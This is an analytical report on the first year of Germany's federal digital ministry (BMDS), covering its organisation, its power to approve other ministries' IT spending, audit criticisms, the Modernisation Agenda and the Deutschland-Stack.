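The BMDS also inherited a much smaller body, the federal company that distributes subsidies for mobile phone masts. The transport ministry had applied in 2024 to close it at the end of 2025. The BMDS wanted to keep it open until the end of 2026 and decide in the meantime whether it was worth continuing. The Bundesrechnungshof recommended that parliament block at least part of the company's 21 million euros for administration until the BMDS had shown that the company was worth continuing.

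### Three organisation charts

The BMDS issued its first draft organisation chart on 18 June 2025, six weeks after the decree. It had six departments:

- communication and strategy,
- central services,
- state modernisation and cutting bureaucracy,
- the Deutschland-Stack,
- digital infrastructure, and
- digital policy and the economy.

The chart divided these into 62 units but named none of their heads, only the minister and his four state secretaries. Philipp Amthor and Thomas Jarzombek were parliamentary state secretaries, who are members of the Bundestag and support a minister politically. Markus Richter and Luise Hölscher were permanent state secretaries, the highest officials in a ministry.

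By 1 August the BMDS had filled in most of the names, though 17 positions were still marked as vacant. The number of units had fallen to 61. A unit for start-ups had disappeared, probably as a result of the negotiations with the economy ministry, which still pays for start-up policy in the draft 2027 budget. The unit that approves IT spending had changed its name from "spending control" to the softer "spending steering" and had gained a "sounding board".

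The third chart, from BMDS (2026) and dated 1 May 2026, shows the same six departments but 58 units, with only five positions marked as vacant. One of the five is for project management, for which the budget committee had approved 14 posts the previous September. Several other units had a temporary contact person instead of a permanent head.

The biggest change was Hölscher's departure, which left Richter as the only permanent state secretary. He oversaw five of the six departments, all except communication and strategy. Having one senior official avoids disputes between two, which may help a ministry assembled from six sources. It also means that one person has to divide his time among broadband, AI policy, federal IT and administrative reform.

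### Computers and a building

For almost eleven months the digital ministry had no IT system of its own and relied on the ministries that had transferred staff to it. Its own system went into regular operation at the end of March 2026. The federal government said the digital ministry was the first ministry to use the ITZBund's standard federal workstation in an environment approved for restricted documents, the lowest level of official secrecy. The digital ministry wants other authorities to use the workstation too.

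The ministry's move to its new offices at Friedrichstraße 108 in Berlin, the former seat of the health ministry, took longer. The chart of August 2025 had included a relocation officer, but the Greens still listed the unfinished move among the delays of the ministry's first year in their question in spring 2026. The BMDS therefore cannot have had all its staff in the building much before the middle of 2026.

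## What power the ministry has over other ministries

Other ministries still plan and pay for much of their own IT. The BMDS can block their projects only through its power to approve IT spending (Zustimmungsvorbehalt). Defence, security and tax are exempt. Elsewhere, the reach of this power depended on the definition of "significant" IT spending, which the decree left to a later agreement.

### What counts as significant spending

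In August 2025, before that agreement existed, Birkenmaier, Mahendran and Heumann (2025) calculated how much money different definitions of "significant" would cover. Their study for the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, *IT-Zustimmungsvorbehalt des Bundesdigitalministeriums*, went through the 5,548 items of the 2024 federal budget and removed the exempt areas. Defence was by far the largest of these, with digital spending of about 3.3 billion euros. If "significant" meant all digital spending above 1 million euros a year, including subsidies for broadband and schools, the BMDS would have a say over about 12 billion euros. If it meant only large items for the administration's own basic IT, the BMDS would have a say over just under 3 billion.

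The study recommended a broad definition, because ministries often pay for software out of budget items meant for other purposes. But it warned that too broad a scope would burden the administration. To use the power well, the BMDS would need data on individual projects instead of budget items, a standard form and review, and criteria derived from a published IT strategy. It would also have to talk to the ministries before they applied. The study advised starting with a few quick successes, for example in buying basic IT.

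The BMDS, the Chancellery and the finance ministry signed the agreement on 27 November 2025. Heise online's *Approval Requirement* reported that a project needs approval if it costs more than 500,000 euros in one year or 3 million euros in total, or if it is strategically important. A set of BMDS slides for the ministries' budget officers, *Überblick Zustimmungsvorbehalt für alle wesentlichen IT-Ausgaben der unmittelbaren Bundesverwaltung* (2025), lists what counts as strategic, including cybersecurity, shared federal applications and any IT project in the coalition agreement. The BMDS itself decides what is significant, and it chose a broad definition that it can change.

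The BMDS can refuse another ministry's project, but it cannot award a contract for a better one in its place. According to heise online, the coalition hoped this limit would reconcile the approval power with the departmental principle. The coalition had rejected a central IT budget, partly because of constitutional concerns. Stefan Heumann, who co-wrote the Agora study, called the approval power probably the BMDS's most important instrument but said a real digital budget would have gone much further. Ralph Brinkhaus, the CDU's digital policy spokesman, called the power a "milestone", and the Green budget politician Moritz Heuberger welcomed the transparency it would bring.

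### How a project gets approved

The BMDS picks out the significant IT projects that federal authorities plan and can approve them, refuse them or attach conditions. It published its criteria in March 2026. If a federal agency wants to spend 800,000 euros in 2027 on software for processing applications, for example, its ministry enters the project in ITR4Web 2.0, a web tool in which federal authorities plan their IT. The deadline for the 2027 budget was 22 April 2026. If the agency wants to build the software on a low-code platform, which lets staff assemble programs largely from ready-made parts, the BMDS will normally approve only two such platforms.

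If the BMDS has not refused the project within 28 days, in this case by 20 May, the project counts as approved. The submitting ministry then applies to the finance ministry for the money. It confirms in writing that it submitted the project on time, that the BMDS has not refused it and that it will observe any conditions. The finance ministry considers the application only if these requirements are met.

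This last step is weaker than the one in the agreement. The BMDS slides quote the agreement as requiring the ministry to confirm that the BMDS had approved the project. The finance ministry's budget circular of 26 January 2026 requires only that the BMDS has not refused it. A project that nobody at the BMDS has examined can therefore receive money under the circular, which the agreement's wording would have prevented. In Britain, according to Birkenmaier and colleagues, ministries may not start or continue a digital project above certain thresholds until a central office has approved it.

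### The first round

heise online had expected the power to apply to the 2026 budget, but the BMDS first used it for the 2027 budget. The Bundesrechnungshof gave the results in a report to the Bundestag's budget committee dated 31 July 2026.

| Projects for the 2027 budget | Number |
|---|---|
| Reported by the ministries | More than 3,400 |
| Subject to approval | 3,081 |
| Approved without conditions | 2,905 |
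| Approved with conditions or advice | 157 |
| Refused | 19 |

The reported projects were worth about 7.1 billion euros, and those approved with conditions or advice were worth about 920 million. All the figures are provisional, and the BMDS described the total as methodologically uncertain. The ministry could not tell how many of the 2,905 unconditional approvals were granted only because the deadline had passed.

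The BMDS thus refused about one project in 160. This low rate does not necessarily mean that its power is weak, since ministries may drop or change projects they expect to fail, though they had little time to do so after the criteria appeared in March. The projects with conditions or advice cost almost 6 million euros on average, against roughly 2 million for all reported projects, so the BMDS seems to have focused more on expensive ones. Conditions or advice do not always show that it changed a project. It often attached them because it could not tell whether a project met the criteria and did not want to delay the project.

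### The auditors' criticisms and the BMDS's replies

The auditors thought the approval power could in principle make IT spending more efficient, but doubted that the procedure made the power strong enough. They made four criticisms.

Ministries did not have to state in ITR4Web, the tool for submitting projects, whether their projects met the BMDS's criteria. They could add such details in free-text fields, but the BMDS often could not tell, for example, which low-code platform a project would use. The BMDS told the auditors that the tool was not yet designed for the approval power and that ministries could also submit projects outside it. It was considering a self-assessment form, but said it could already check the criteria in principle. The auditors welcomed the planned changes but said the new version of the tool must show whether projects meet the criteria.

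A non-European company supplies one of the two approved low-code platforms. This could conflict with the standards for the planned Deutschland-Stack, which favour European products. When the BMDS chose the two platforms, it was already examining a third that met the standards and was meant to replace one of them eventually. The BMDS replied that the standards were not final and that few projects involved low-code. The Bundesrechnungshof answered that the BMDS should apply the existing standards, and found it incomprehensible that it was promoting a platform that might violate them. The damage is limited because there are few such projects, but a ministry that adopts the platform now may have to replace it later.

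The auditors considered it unrealistic to examine more than 3,000 projects in 28 days. Even if all 13 posts granted for the approval power had been filled, each official would have had to examine more than 230. The auditors suggested defining significant spending more narrowly and using AI to speed up the analysis.

The BMDS said it had never planned to examine everything in that time. It had chosen a broad definition to gain an overview of federal IT and had concentrated on priority subjects. It also planned to use AI and to continue its checks after the deadline, when it said it could still attach conditions or refuse a project, even one already under way. The auditors doubted that it could, because the agreement does not provide for new conditions or refusals once the budget procedure is over. They also argued that ministries must be able to rely on money they have received, and that the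 deadline would be pointless if the BMDS could ignore it.

The agreement says that the approval power applies "before, during and after" the preparation of the budget, which gives the BMDS some support for rejecting a project late. But there is no procedure for the last stage, so a minister whose project was rejected then would have good grounds to object. The broad definition lets the BMDS know about far more projects than it can control. This is useful because the interior ministry had previously failed to get funding for a tool that would have shown the whole IT budget.

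Ministries must observe the BMDS's conditions, but nobody has settled how the BMDS will check compliance or what happens if a ministry ignores them. The auditors expected the 2027 budget to include the money for these projects without any block on spending it, so a ministry could spend the money and disregard the conditions. For projects lasting several years, the BMDS could check compliance in the next round, but by then the ministry may have signed contracts that make a refusal unrealistic. The BMDS said it would follow up on its conditions in regular talks. The auditors replied that such talks are not binding and called on the BMDS and the finance ministry to agree at least on how to monitor compliance.

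This last gap seems the most serious, because more staff or better software could solve the problem of unexamined projects but would not stop a ministry from ignoring a condition. In November 2025 the budget committee had asked for a procedure that released money only after ministries had proved that their projects were economical, met federal standards and served the government's digital goals. Under approval by silence, the BMDS has to find a reason to refuse instead.

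According to the Modernisation Agenda, the power is expected to reduce IT costs measurably within 24 months, and the BMDS is to evaluate it in the third year. The first round gives no figure for savings.

### The Modernisation Agenda

The BMDS also coordinates the Modernisation Agenda, the federal reform programme that the cabinet adopted on 1 October 2025. It covers cutting bureaucracy, better law-making, public services, personnel and the efficiency of the federal administration. The BMDS's *Modernisierungsagenda* (2025) leaves the individual ministries responsible for the measures. The cabinet promised to respect the departmental principle while interpreting it in a modern way, and to "promote and recommend" the reuse of shared solutions, but this wording gives the BMDS no right to impose those solutions.

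The agenda highlights 23 "lever projects" that are supposed to bring noticeable improvements. The BMDS cannot complete many of them itself. For instance, the federal finance administration is building a system to pay benefits directly into people's bank accounts, and the defence and economy ministries drafted a law to speed up military procurement. A plan to let people found a company within 24 hours depends on replacing 6,000 local variants of the process with one.

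The BMDS chairs a committee of state secretaries that steers the agenda. As chair, it can call attention to a late project, but the ministry responsible still has to deliver it. The Bundesrechnungshof found that the agenda makes it difficult for the committee to know which projects are late. One target is to use AI to automate administrative services within six months, but the agenda does not specify which services or how many. The six months run from the start of the measure, which has no date, so nobody can tell when the target is overdue. The auditors had criticised vague targets in earlier digital strategies a year before. Some targets can be checked by counting, such as the promise to digitalise ten important public services and five internal procedures on a shared platform.

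The agenda required the BMDS to provide a project management tool for all ministries within four months. A pilot version was ready in February 2026, but the BMDS advised the other ministries not to use it, because entering more data would make it harder to move to the final version. The BMDS had planned to start regular operation in autumn 2026, but later told the auditors that it would put regular operation out to tender by early 2027 at the latest. In May 2026 the pilot contained the agenda's measures and targets but too little information to show progress.

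The BMDS defended the agenda as a lean document for guiding the government. It promised to press the ministries for start dates, end dates and indicators once the tool was available, and to develop measurable indicators for the agenda's broader aims. The auditors accepted these promises but still said the tool was coming far too late. The other ministries' independence only partly explains the missing dates and indicators, since the BMDS itself was responsible for the tool.

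On 4 December 2025, the Chancellor and the heads of the state governments agreed on a joint reform programme, the *Föderale Modernisierungsagenda*. Its measures may not burden public budgets, and the BMDS shares the monitoring with the Chancellery and the state chancelleries. The federal government told parliament that the BMDS's 2026 budget has no separate item for the programme, although the ministry can use its general funds for state modernisation.

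According to a progress report by the Bundesregierung (2026), all federal and state ministries are reviewing reporting duties to see which reports they still need to demand. The BMDS plans to supply an AI tool for this, but the ministries conduct the review. The BMDS also presents faster building permits and online car registration as benefits of the joint programme, and local authorities handle much of that work.

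### The Deutschland-Stack

With the Deutschland-Stack, the BMDS hopes to make shared IT useful enough that other authorities adopt it. Federal, state and local authorities are supposed to build their online services from common components for tasks such as payments and data exchange. The BMDS wants to provide a first version in early 2028. It chooses the components but is not responsible for all of them. It also cannot make them binding on the states without a decision by the IT Planning Council, in which the federal government and the states coordinate their IT.

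| Component | Responsible body | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| App for identification with the identity card | Interior ministry | In use |
| Digital wallet | BMDS | In development since 2024 |
| System for retrieving data from official registers | BMDS | In development since 2025 |
| Data exchange between authorities | FITKO | In use |
| Electronic mailbox for citizens and businesses | FITKO | Planning began in mid-2025 |
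| Payment service | BMDS | To be developed |

These components can work together only if their developers follow the same standards. By February 2026 the BMDS had drawn up a list of 128 proposed standards and technologies. The IT Planning Council adopted 49 in March, including several that were not on the list. It approved just under a third of the BMDS's proposals on AI and none of those on low-code. More than 30 formats and other rules were still undecided, including how to choose language models and make their results traceable.

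The BMDS's website showed all 128 proposals without marking which ones were binding. The ministry told the auditors at the Bundesrechnungshof that it published drafts early so that others could comment, and that a complete list would make no sense in a fast-moving industry. Neither is a reason not to label the standards that the council had already adopted. The auditors made the same objection and warned that companies and authorities could not plan their investments reliably.

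The auditors also criticised the BMDS for producing its first overall timetable only in May 2026, and without analysing how the projects depend on one another. At a workshop in April, the BMDS had found that existing components would need changes to meet the new standards and that the project schedules did not allow for this work. In response to the auditors, the ministry said it was developing the Stack step by step. It has since set up reporting for the Stack's core, and in June the IT Planning Council required it to provide a binding timetable. The auditors want the reporting to cover the entire Stack and consider the 2028 date at risk.

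The BMDS is not solely to blame for the missing standards, because it needs the states' consent for binding ones. But it did control the timetable and the labels on its website. The delay also weakens its approval power, because it can hardly refuse a project for breaking standards that do not yet exist.

### Assessments of the government's progress

In April 2026, Bitkom's *Ein Jahr Digitalministerium* counted 221 digital policy projects across the government. The results for the other ministries are what remains after subtracting the projects Bitkom assigned to the BMDS.

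| | Finished | Begun | Not started | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMDS | 9 | 35 | 21 | 65 |
| Other ministries | 10 | 83 | 63 | 156 |
| Government as a whole | 19 | 118 | 84 | 221 |

The BMDS had finished about 14 percent of its projects and the other ministries about 6 percent. This suggests that the BMDS worked faster on the projects it led than the other ministries did on theirs, though the count gives equal weight to a small legal change and a national IT system. Bitkom projected that, at the current pace, the government would complete 95 projects, or 43 percent, by the end of its term. At 19 a year, it would complete only 76 in four years, so Bitkom must have measured the pace differently. Bitkom also counted projects by subject and found that work had begun on all seven Deutschland-Stack projects but that none was finished.

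The government preferred to stress the measures it had launched to reduce bureaucracy. In July 2026 the Bundesregierung (2026) estimated their effect at about 9.8 billion euros a year. This is the government's own figure and covers measures from the whole cabinet, so it is weak evidence of the BMDS's influence. In a speech on the ministry's first year, Wildberger said that AI could cut the work of checking complex infrastructure permits by more than 80 percent (Bundesregierung, *zur Zwischenbilanz des BMDS nach einem Jahr*, 2026). Applicants will benefit only where the permitting authorities use AI.

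In June, *Die Staatsmodernisierung zieht sich* (Maier, 2026) contrasted Wildberger's positive assessment with the slow pace of reform and reported the Left's criticism that workers were losing rights. The Greens still wanted a strong digital ministry that could steer the others. In July, they asked the government how far it had carried out the federal modernisation agenda, in *Aktueller Umsetzungsstand der Modernisierungsagenda Bund* (Heuberger, Dillschneider and colleagues, 2026).

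On 7 October 2026 the cabinet adopted its own report on the first year of state modernisation. According to the Bundestag's *Bundesregierung meldet Fortschritte bei Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), five of the 23 lever projects were complete and 18 were under way, and the government acknowledged that more work was necessary. The industry association Bitkom wanted faster progress, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Bitkom mahnt zu mehr Tempo*. In the Stuttgarter Zeitung commentary *Er hat einiges erreicht*, Rebekka Wiese credited Wildberger with some achievements but thought people could easily miss them.

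The five completed projects are weak evidence of the BMDS's power over other ministries, because some lever projects were well advanced before the Modernisation Agenda existed. The cabinet approved the military procurement bill in July 2025 and a bill to reduce bureaucracy in nursing care in August, weeks before it adopted the agenda, which the BMDS coordinates.
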